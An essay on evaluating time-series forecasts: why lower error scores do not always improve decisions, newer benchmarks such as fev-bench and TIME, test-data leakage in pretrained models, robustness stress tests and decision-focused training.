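A better forecast can fail to help because the person or program that receives it can't make good use of it. *When Better Traffic Forecasts Fail to Improve Signal Control* (Long, Lei and colleagues, 2026) studied this with traffic records from 29 days in Xuancheng, China. The researchers' forecasts of vehicles entering a network of nine junctions had an MAE 4.0% lower than that of the historical average. They then used forecasts to set the traffic lights in a simulation, and compared the queues with those under the same control program without information about future traffic.

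Over seven test days, queues were 6.1% longer with the forecasts, but the 95% interval runs from 12.9% longer to 1.2% shorter. Even with exact knowledge of when vehicles would set off, queues were 3.4% longer than without it. The share of time that roads were nearly full fell by 3.8% with this knowledge, but the interval for that change also includes zero.

Seven of the nine junctions had only one useful signal setting, so no forecast could have changed what the program did there. The program also used a simplified model of how vehicles leave a junction, and vehicles' departure times differ from their arrival times. Long and colleagues checked that the program could in principle use information about the future. In an artificial case with a known burst of traffic, that information cut the program's internal cost measure by 61.5%. The failure on real traffic is therefore stronger evidence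 about this control system than about the value of accurate traffic forecasts.

People can also make decisions that don't follow from their forecasts. In the M6 competition, from 2022 to early 2023, teams forecast the returns of 50 US stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds every four weeks and chose how to invest in them. Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues scored the forecasts with a measure related to CRPS and the investments by return relative to risk (*The M6 forecasting competition*, 2023).

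Of the 163 teams that took part from the start, 38 beat a forecasting benchmark that gave each asset an equal chance of landing in each fifth of the ranking by return. Forty-seven beat an equal investment in all 100 assets, and 11 did both, about as many as one would expect if the two successes were unrelated ($38\times47/163\approx11$). Teams' forecasting ranks explained only about a tenth of the variation in their investment ranks (R-squared of 0.099). On average, the best forecasters built rather inefficient portfolios.

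The M6 competition tested whether good forecasters were also good investors, not what happens when an investor switches to a better forecast. Teams didn't have to base their investments on their forecasts, and Makridakis and colleagues found only a limited connection between the two. They also acknowledged that one year is too short to separate skill from luck in investing.

### When a lower error is a safe guide

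In some decisions, a lower error means a lower cost. If a company orders exactly the forecast amount, and a unit too many costs the same as a unit too few, its average cost from forecast errors is the MAE multiplied by that unit cost. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020) similarly recommends absolute error because the risks, profits and costs of most electricity trading depend linearly on forecast errors. If costs instead grow with the square of the error, as they may when large misses require overtime or emergency deliveries, MSE measures them directly.

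Squared error is also a reasonable guide when the user can adjust a decision by small amounts. Let $L(a)$ be the expected cost of an action $a$, such as how much power to generate, and suppose that this cost varies smoothly around its lowest point $a^*$. The slope there is zero, so for a small mistake $e$ in the action,

$$L(a^*+e) - L(a^*) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}L''(a^*)\,e^2.$$

Small errors in either direction then cause about the same loss, and halving them cuts the loss to a quarter. This applies to errors in the quantity that determines the action. For a shop with many possible levels of demand, that quantity is the 0.9 quantile of demand, so a smaller error in the mean helps only if the forecast of the quantile improves too.

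When people use a forecast to choose between a few options, a lower error doesn't always lead to a better decision. Suppose a utility starts a spare power plant whenever it forecasts demand above 100 MW. Forecasts of 101 and 140 MW lead to the same action, but a forecast of 99 MW leads to the opposite one. Improving a forecast helps only if it moves the forecast across that threshold, and a model with a lower average error can still put demand on the wrong side of it more often.

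Large differences in error are safer to rely on than small ones. For a company that orders the forecast amount and loses more from a shortage than from a leftover unit,

$$c_o\times\text{MAE} \;\le\; \text{expected cost} \;\le\; c_u\times\text{MAE}.$$

For a given MAE, the cost is lowest when every error is an overestimate and highest when every error is an underestimate. A model is therefore certain to cost less than a rival if the rival's MAE is more than $c_u/c_o$ times as large. With $c_u = 9$ and $c_o = 1$, the rival's MAE must be more than nine times as large. This is the worst case, and smaller gaps are often enough in practice. In the Walmart simulation, the naive forecast's MAE was only 21% higher than the LSTM's, but the naive forecast cost more at every shortage penalty tested, the highest of which was ten times the cost of a leftover unit.

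Differences between recent benchmark leaders are much smaller than that. In the ETTm1 results that Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto reported, the method with the lowest MAE beat the other two by at most 1.9%. That margin would guarantee a lower cost only if the costs of forecasting too high and too low were within 1.9% of each other.

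## What could replace a single error score?

A 2% lead in MAE guarantees little about costs, so researchers could change how they score forecasts. Some proposals keep average error but improve the data used to calculate it. Others add measures of structure or robustness, and the most radical proposals judge a forecast by the decision it leads to. Any of these could become a new target, so researchers would still need to ask whether a model could do well on it without becoming more useful.

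### Broader data, the same kind of score

Three newer benchmarks still use average error but calculate it on far more varied data. They mainly test pretrained forecasting models on series the models did not see in training. GIFT-Eval appeared in 2024, *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) followed with 100 tasks, and TIME (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) appeared in February 2026.

| | Standard long-horizon datasets | GIFT-Eval | fev-bench | TIME |
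|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 9 | 55 | 96 | 50 |
| Tasks | 36 | 97 | 100 | 98 |
| Tasks with outside inputs | 0 | 0 | 46 | 0 |
| Horizons | Mostly 96 to 720 steps | Set by the data's frequency | Set by typical use | Set by each dataset's use |
| Forecasts scored | Point | Point and quantile | Point and quantile | Point and quantile |

GIFT-Eval comes with a separate collection of about 230 billion data points, so developers can train a model without using the 177 million in the test set.

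The main addition in fev-bench is *covariates*, outside inputs such as prices, promotions or weather. On 42 tasks with covariates that change over time, Amazon's Chronos-2 beat the seasonal naive forecast by 47.0% with them and by 40.9% without them, so using them lowered its error by about 10%. For TabPFN-TS, another pretrained model, they lowered error by about 13%. Forecasting several related series together, which benchmarks have long tested, lowered error by only about 1%. Most pretrained models ignore covariates, and Shchur and colleagues blame benchmarks that never rewarded their use. They don't test that explanation, but the size of the gain those models miss supports their case for broader data.

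fev-bench summarises results in two ways. The *win rate* is the chance that a model beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task. The *skill score* measures how far a model reduces the error of the seasonal naive forecast. It is one minus the same geometric mean of error ratios that GIFT-Eval uses, with limits on extreme ratios. The two summaries can disagree. On probabilistic forecasts, a combination of classical statistical methods has a win rate of 45.5%, against 34.4% for CatBoost, a method based on decision trees. But CatBoost has the higher skill score, 23.0% against 20.7%. It loses more often but avoids some large errors.

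Shchur and colleagues redraw the 100 tasks at random, with repeats, 1,000 times to check whether a lead depends on the choice of tasks. Chronos-2 keeps a clear lead over every other model. TiRex and TimesFM-2.5, which come second and third by win rate, are too close to separate. Many of the people who built fev-bench also built Chronos-2, but the model is also among the top three on TIME.

These summaries are already spreading. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for forecasts of what happens after an intervention, uses both. Developers also use them to announce wins. *A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks* (2026) reports the strongest overall win rates on fev-bench for its own model, though it describes the model as comparable to Chronos-2 and one version of Toto, Datadog's pretrained model. Intervals beside the ranking let readers see that first place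 is close to a tie.

TIME uses datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used, such as Australian ocean currents and Singapore car parks. Its designers chose forecast horizons to suit each use. For water quality measured every 15 minutes, for example, models forecast four hours, one day and three days ahead. They also removed series that looked like pure noise and replaced extreme values they judged to be recording errors. They set a wide threshold to preserve real spikes, but a deployed model would still face the faulty readings.

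Newer versions of TimesFM, Moirai and Chronos beat the older versions on these less familiar data. Qiao and colleagues conclude that the models have really improved and not just adapted to old benchmarks. This is good evidence against the view that recent progress is an illusion. It doesn't rule out some overfitting, because Qiao and colleagues don't compare the size of the gains on old and new data.

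Better data do not fix the weaknesses of the score itself. Qiao and colleagues show a TimesFM-2.5 forecast that misses the distinct spikes in the series but has a MASE of 0.662, well below 1, the value that represents the baseline's past error. They also find that nearly flat forecasts can score competitively on volatile series, and that the ranking of models changes when scores are averaged over individual series instead of tasks.

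### Test data in the training data

A pretrained model may have been trained on a benchmark's test data. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) traced the datasets behind 22 published models and found that only 6% of 401 datasets had never appeared in any model's training data. For example, developers of Lag-Llama and Timer trained on a set of Australian electricity demand series that developers of Chronos and TimesFM used to test forecasts of unseen data.

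The overlaps are hard to find because people rename, rescale and resample datasets. One public archive contains both the Australian demand data and, under a different name, a subset of the same data divided by 1,000. Meyer and colleagues cite documented cases in which leakage improved test scores by more than 50%.

Information can also leak when the training and test sets share no data, if a model trains on related series from the test period. In an experiment with Madrid public transport data, a model forecast metro ridership without access to the metro series. Its MAE was 439 when the training data for buses, trains and roads stopped before the test period, and 248, or 43% lower, when they continued through it. However, almost all the training series were closely related to the target.

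Meyer and colleagues tested a more diluted form of leakage, using the stock market crash of early 2020. They trained a small Transformer on 484 series, including seven stock indices, and had it forecast an eighth index, the S&P 500. When the training data for the seven indices ran to the end of 2020 instead of stopping in 2019, the average MAE up to 1 May fell from 217 to 190, and eight of ten training runs improved. After that date the two versions did equally well. The effect is plausible, but the test covers only one event and one target series. Meyer and colleagues say the size of such leakage in real pretrained models remains largely unknown.

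fev-bench relies on developers to report overlaps. The reported share of its tasks is 0% for Chronos-2, 1% for TiRex, 8% for Toto, 10% for TimesFM-2.5 and 28% for Moirai-2.0. On those tasks, fev-bench replaces a model's score with that of Chronos-Bolt, an older model with no reported overlap. This removes the benefit of leakage for strong models, though a model weaker than Chronos-Bolt would gain from reporting an overlap. When Shchur and colleagues left out Moirai-2.0 and dropped the ten tasks that any other model had seen, the ranking stayed the same.

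These percentages depend on the definition of overlap. fev-bench does not count training on the same data at another frequency as overlap, but Meyer and colleagues think a benchmark should. Their argument is better, because the daily totals of a series can be calculated from the hourly values a model was trained on.

Outsiders may be able to detect some leakage by briefly training a finished model on a suspect dataset, as Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) do in *TSFMAudit*. If the model's error falls quickly while its parameters barely change, it may have already trained on that data. Easy data can produce the same pattern, so they compare the model with others that have not seen the dataset. The method beat ten alternatives, most of them borrowed from language-model research. But Li and colleagues had to judge it against developers' own records, so how well it finds undisclosed data is uncertain.

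Documented training sources differ widely between models. Of 137 datasets, they covered 12 for TimesFM 2.0, 19 for Chronos and 132 for the first Moirai. The 137 include GIFT-Eval's training collection as well as its test data, so these figures are not rates of test-set leakage.

Meyer and colleagues propose using new test data that starts after the last date in any competing model's training data. This would prevent both kinds of leakage. Shchur and colleagues object that researchers would have to wait months for outcomes, which is too slow for developing models. Developers can use both approaches, with a fixed benchmark for daily work and later data to confirm an important claim.

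### Judging structure as well as error

Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto propose judging forecasts on three dimensions. *Statistical fidelity* is how close a forecast is to the outcomes, measured by scores such as MASE and CRPS. *Structural coherence* is whether it preserves trend and seasonality and adjusts to lasting changes. *Decision-level relevance* is whether it helps with a task, such as planning when shortages cost more than surpluses. They suggest measuring structural coherence by calculating standard statistics, such as the strength of the trend or seasonal pattern, from the forecasts.

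A forecast can do well on such statistics without containing any new information. Suppose that demand followed the cycle 10, 12, 14, 12 last week and rises to 13, 15, 17, 15 this week:

| Forecast | Values | Seasonal pattern | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat last week | 10, 12, 14, 12 | Perfect | 9 |
| Flat at the new level | 15, 15, 15, 15 | None | 2 |

When a series with a weekly pattern rises to a new level, a forecast that repeats last week preserves the pattern but misses the rise, which is the only new information. A flat forecast at the new level loses the pattern. A structural score should therefore measure whether a forecast predicts changes in structure. An evaluator could subtract last season's values from both the forecast and the outcome, then compare what remains. A forecast that copies last season would predict no change and earn no credit.

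Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto also recommend examining errors window by window. They suggest plots that compare the distribution of errors with a reference distribution, so that unusual windows stand out. High error in such a window may come from a sudden break in the data rather than a weakness in the model. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto don't test whether their dimensions would change the ranking of models.

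TIME applies this idea by splitting each series into trend, seasonal pattern and remainder, then labelling it high or low on six features and as stationary or not. A stationary series is roughly one whose behaviour stays stable over time. Model performance differs much more on strongly seasonal series than on weakly seasonal ones, so much of the leading models' advantage comes from handling seasonality better. Toto ranks third on non-stationary series but sixth on stationary ones.

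Seven labels with two values each also give 128 possible types of series, and TIME can produce a leaderboard for any of them. If its twelve models were equally good and luck were independent across types, each would lead about eleven of the 128 rankings. Even a few extra measures make a win much easier to claim. With ten equally good models and independent measures, the chance that a given model comes first on at least one is

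$$1-0.9^m$$

for $m$ measures, or 10% for one, 27% for three and 65% for ten. Real measures overlap, so the true figures are lower. But authors who can choose which measure to emphasise after seeing the results have more freedom than authors who must report one score.

### Testing models with faulty inputs

Stress tests measure how a model behaves when something goes wrong. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TS-Fault*, damaged the input to 21 models in four ways, at five levels of severity, on six standard datasets. They placed each fault in a stretch of the look-back window that was likely to matter, such as one near a peak or a change in behaviour. They had each model forecast 96 steps from both the clean and the faulty input, then scored both forecasts against the same outcomes.

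| Fault | Median rise in MSE | Correlation between clean and faulty rankings |
|---|---|---|
| A brief shock, displaced in time | 3.7% | 0.93 |
| Broken links between related series | 0.1% | 0.95 |
| A change in behaviour, with missing data | About 18,000% | 0.03 |
| A sensor fault that spreads to other series | About 1,400% | 0.06 |

The ordinary ranking remains a good guide for the first two faults in the table but is useless for the other two. Across all the faults, models that were more accurate on clean data tended to be less robust (rank correlation −0.54). Zhao and colleagues warn that choosing models by clean error could favour the most fragile ones.

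Their results also show how a robustness score can mislead:

| Model | MSE on clean input | MSE on faulty input | Robustness rank of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS | 0.449 | 21.6 | 7 |
| TimesFM | 0.516 | 162.7 | 18 |
| iTransformer | 0.529 | 83.2 | 21 |
| LSTM | 0.733 | 0.78 | 2 |
| TCN (a convolutional network) | 0.874 | 7.4 | 1 |
| Naive forecast | 1.238 | 129.5 | 4 |

The robustness rank uses each model's median percentage rise in error. The naive forecast ranks fourth for robustness, yet its average error on faulty input is the fourth highest. A model that always predicted the training mean would count as perfectly robust, because its error would be the same with and without a fault. If the test data resembled the training data, its MSE would be around 1, which is lower than that of every model except LSTM and another recurrent network, GRU, on faulty input.

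The problem is worst for the change in behaviour. When a power grid enters emergency operation, future demand usually reflects the change. TS-Fault always scores against the original future values, so a model that follows the new pattern gets a large error. The test therefore rewards models for ignoring the input, which is right when a sensor breaks, even when the world has changed and ignoring it is wrong.

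Many of the faults are also very large. The naive forecast repeats the last recorded value, so its error is the distance from that value to the outcomes. An MSE of 129.5 on standardised data implies a typical distance of about 11 standard deviations, although a few extreme cases contribute much of it. A simple range check could catch many such readings before they reached the model. The tests are therefore better evidence about models without such checks than about complete forecasting systems.

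In a separate proposal, Zhao and colleagues argue that benchmarks should record the scenario, fault and severity of every stress test. They also suggest measures closer to what operators need, such as how long a forecast takes to recover. They have not yet tested their framework, but it allows the outcomes to change along with the input, which would fix the main flaw in TS-Fault.

One objection is that developers would tune models to the published faults. A benchmark could publish the types of fault but keep some combinations secret, so that developers couldn't memorise particular settings. But a model that distrusts all recent data would still do well on the hidden combinations if the outcomes never changed. Including cases where outcomes change would help address this.

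Zhao and colleagues argue that new faults also protect against leakage, since a model cannot have seen them before. This protection is incomplete when the target stays the same, because a model that has memorised the series might still recognise it and recall the real outcomes.

### Training on the cost of a decision

*Decision-focused learning* replaces forecast error in training with the cost of the decision that follows. Write $x_i$ for a past, $y_i$ for its outcome, $\hat{y}_\theta(x_i)$ for the forecast of a model with parameters $\theta$, $a(\cdot)$ for the rule that turns a forecast into an action, and $C$ for the cost. Training looks for the parameters that minimise

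$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C\bigl(a(\hat{y}_\theta(x_i)),\,y_i\bigr).$$

Suppose a shop loses 9 on each missed sale and 1 on each leftover unit, and orders exactly what its model forecasts. A model trained on those costs learns to forecast the 0.9 quantile, 120, instead of the mean, 100, which cuts the shop's expected cost from 100 to 20.

This kind of training is harder when a decision changes abruptly at a threshold. If a utility starts a spare plant whenever forecast demand exceeds 100 MW, changing a forecast from 140 to 139 MW has no effect on the cost, so the training algorithm gets no signal about which way to adjust the model. Researchers often replace the abrupt switch with a gradual one during training, but the model then minimises an approximation of the real cost.

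A forecast trained for one user can be bad for another. Suppose that shop B sells the same product to the same kind of customers, but loses 1 on a missed sale and 9 on a leftover unit:

| Forecast and order | Expected cost for shop A | Expected cost for shop B |
|---|---|---|
| 120, trained on shop A's costs | 20 | 180 |
| 100, the mean | 100 | 100 |
| 80, trained on shop B's costs | 180 | 20 |

Shop B would do better with the mean than with shop A's forecast. A probabilistic forecast that gives 80 and 120 equal chances would let both shops reach a cost of 20. Decision-focused learning therefore suits a company with one well-understood decision better than a public benchmark or a widely shared model.

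The simulated cost is also a proxy, and it might leave out customers who never return after finding an empty shelf. Training searches over a model's parameters for anything that lowers this cost, whereas an evaluator only compares a few finished models. An omission in the cost formula could therefore do more damage in training than in evaluation, as squared error did once weather models were trained on it. In an experiment, Kourentzes and colleagues improved service by fitting forecasts to a service target, but some of that gain probably came from larger safety stocks.

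### Certifying that a leaderboard winner is the wrong choice

A company can also leave the models unchanged and test whether the leaderboard winner is the best one for its purpose. Kim (2026), in *From Forecasting Leaderboards to Deployment Decisions*, sets out a protocol for this. Despite its name, the protocol does not certify that a model is ready for use. It certifies that the most accurate model is *not* the best choice for a particular decision, and only when the evidence passes all these checks:

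1. The most accurate model is also the most useful when changing actions costs nothing.
2. Another model is more useful when changing actions has a cost.
3. The difference is not a near-tie.
4. The loss from choosing the most accurate model is statistically clear.
5. The result recurs across enough repetitions.

In one case, models gave hourly risk scores for traffic, and a fixed rule issued alerts for the 249 highest scores. A model that reacted quickly to recent data had the best forecast score and was the most useful when there was no penalty for switching alerts on and off. With a penalty, a smoother model was more useful in all 100 repetitions, because the reactive model's alerts kept switching on and off.

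Kim then applied the protocol to 362 other combinations of data, models and decisions. In 155 of them, the most accurate model was not the most useful, but none passed every check:

| Why the case failed | Cases |
|---|---|
| The two winners already differed without switching costs | 96 |
| The result depended on a near-tie | 2 |
| The loss was not statistically clear | 32 |
| The result did not recur often enough | 25 |

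The leaderboard winner was not necessarily safe in all 155. The 96 cases failed because something other than switching costs might explain the mismatch. That matters to a researcher studying switching costs, but a company would still want to know that another model served it better. Kim also says that failing a check does not show that a model is safe.

Approving a model would require a different test. A company could decide how much extra cost it would tolerate relative to the best rival, then accept a model only if the upper end of the confidence interval for that extra cost stayed below the limit. With little data, the interval would be wide and the model would fail, so approval would depend on evidence that the extra cost was tolerable.

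The result would still depend on the decision rule. The traffic rule issues alerts without accounting for the drawbacks of changing them. A better rule might keep an alert on unless the forecast changed substantially, and the reactive model might then be the most useful again.

### The case for one agreed score

Anyone with the forecasts and the outcomes can calculate a shared error score in seconds, without building a simulated warehouse or asking a power company for its costs. Scores can be compared between papers that follow the same set-up. The rankings are also hard to dispute, because authors who have agreed to be ranked by CRPS cannot switch to a measure of trend after losing.

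Shchur and colleagues add a statistical reason for using one metric per task. Different metrics have different best forecasts, so a task that combines conflicting metrics has no clear objective. fev-bench therefore ranks point forecasts by MASE and probabilistic forecasts by a separate score.

A single score can also represent many users at once. Let $\hat{y}_q$ be a forecast of the $q$ quantile. CRPS is then

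$$\int_0^1 2\max\bigl\{q\,(y-\hat{y}_q),\;(1-q)(\hat{y}_q-y)\bigr\}\,dq.$$

For each $q$, the expression inside the integral is twice the cost to a shop that loses $q$ on a missed sale and $1-q$ on a leftover unit, and that orders the quantile suited to those costs. CRPS therefore averages over shops with every ratio of these two costs. A model with a lower CRPS leads to lower costs for these shops on average, though it may lead to higher costs for the shop at $q=0.9$.

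CRPS does not cover every kind of decision. Suppose demand on each of two days will be 80 or 120, with equal chances. The total is 160 or 240 if the days always match, and 200 if they are always opposite. A company with one delivery to cover both days needs to know which case it faces, but the separate forecasts for each day are identical in the two cases, and so is their CRPS. Batteries and other systems whose state carries over from one time step to the next raise the same problem.

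### Combining one ranking with other tests

The strongest combination is to keep one score for ranking and publish the forecasts behind it. Researchers would choose a probabilistic score in advance, report it relative to the seasonal naive forecast with an uncertainty interval, and confirm major claims on data from after the models were trained. TIME already stores each model's quantile forecasts for every window. Other people can use such records to calculate the costs of their own decisions, without the whole field having to agree on those costs.

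fev-bench scores nine quantiles, from 0.1 to 0.9, and adds their errors into one number. It could also report each quantile's error separately with little extra work. A shop for which each unit short costs 9 and each unit left over costs 1 would look at the error for the 0.9 quantile, while the ranking would still use the total. For decisions that depend on several time steps together, models would need to produce sample paths, which are complete possible futures, instead of separate quantiles for each step.

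Stress tests and measures of structure would work best as warnings beside the ranking, much as ECMWF publishes supplementary scores beside its headline ones. A model that failed on a broken sensor would carry a warning, but passing the test would not count as a new state of the art. Researchers would then have less incentive to invent measures that favour their own models. Stress tests should also include the training mean and the seasonal naive forecast as baselines, so that a model gets no credit for ignoring its input or repeating the previous season.

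Decision tests are best used at the end, when a user is choosing between models that the ranking cannot separate. This extends the near-tie rule of Green and colleagues from realism to cost. For example, a retailer deciding between TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 could apply its own ordering rule to both models' forecasts of last year's sales, then check the model with the lower ordering costs on later months, because a difference between two similar models in one year may be luck.
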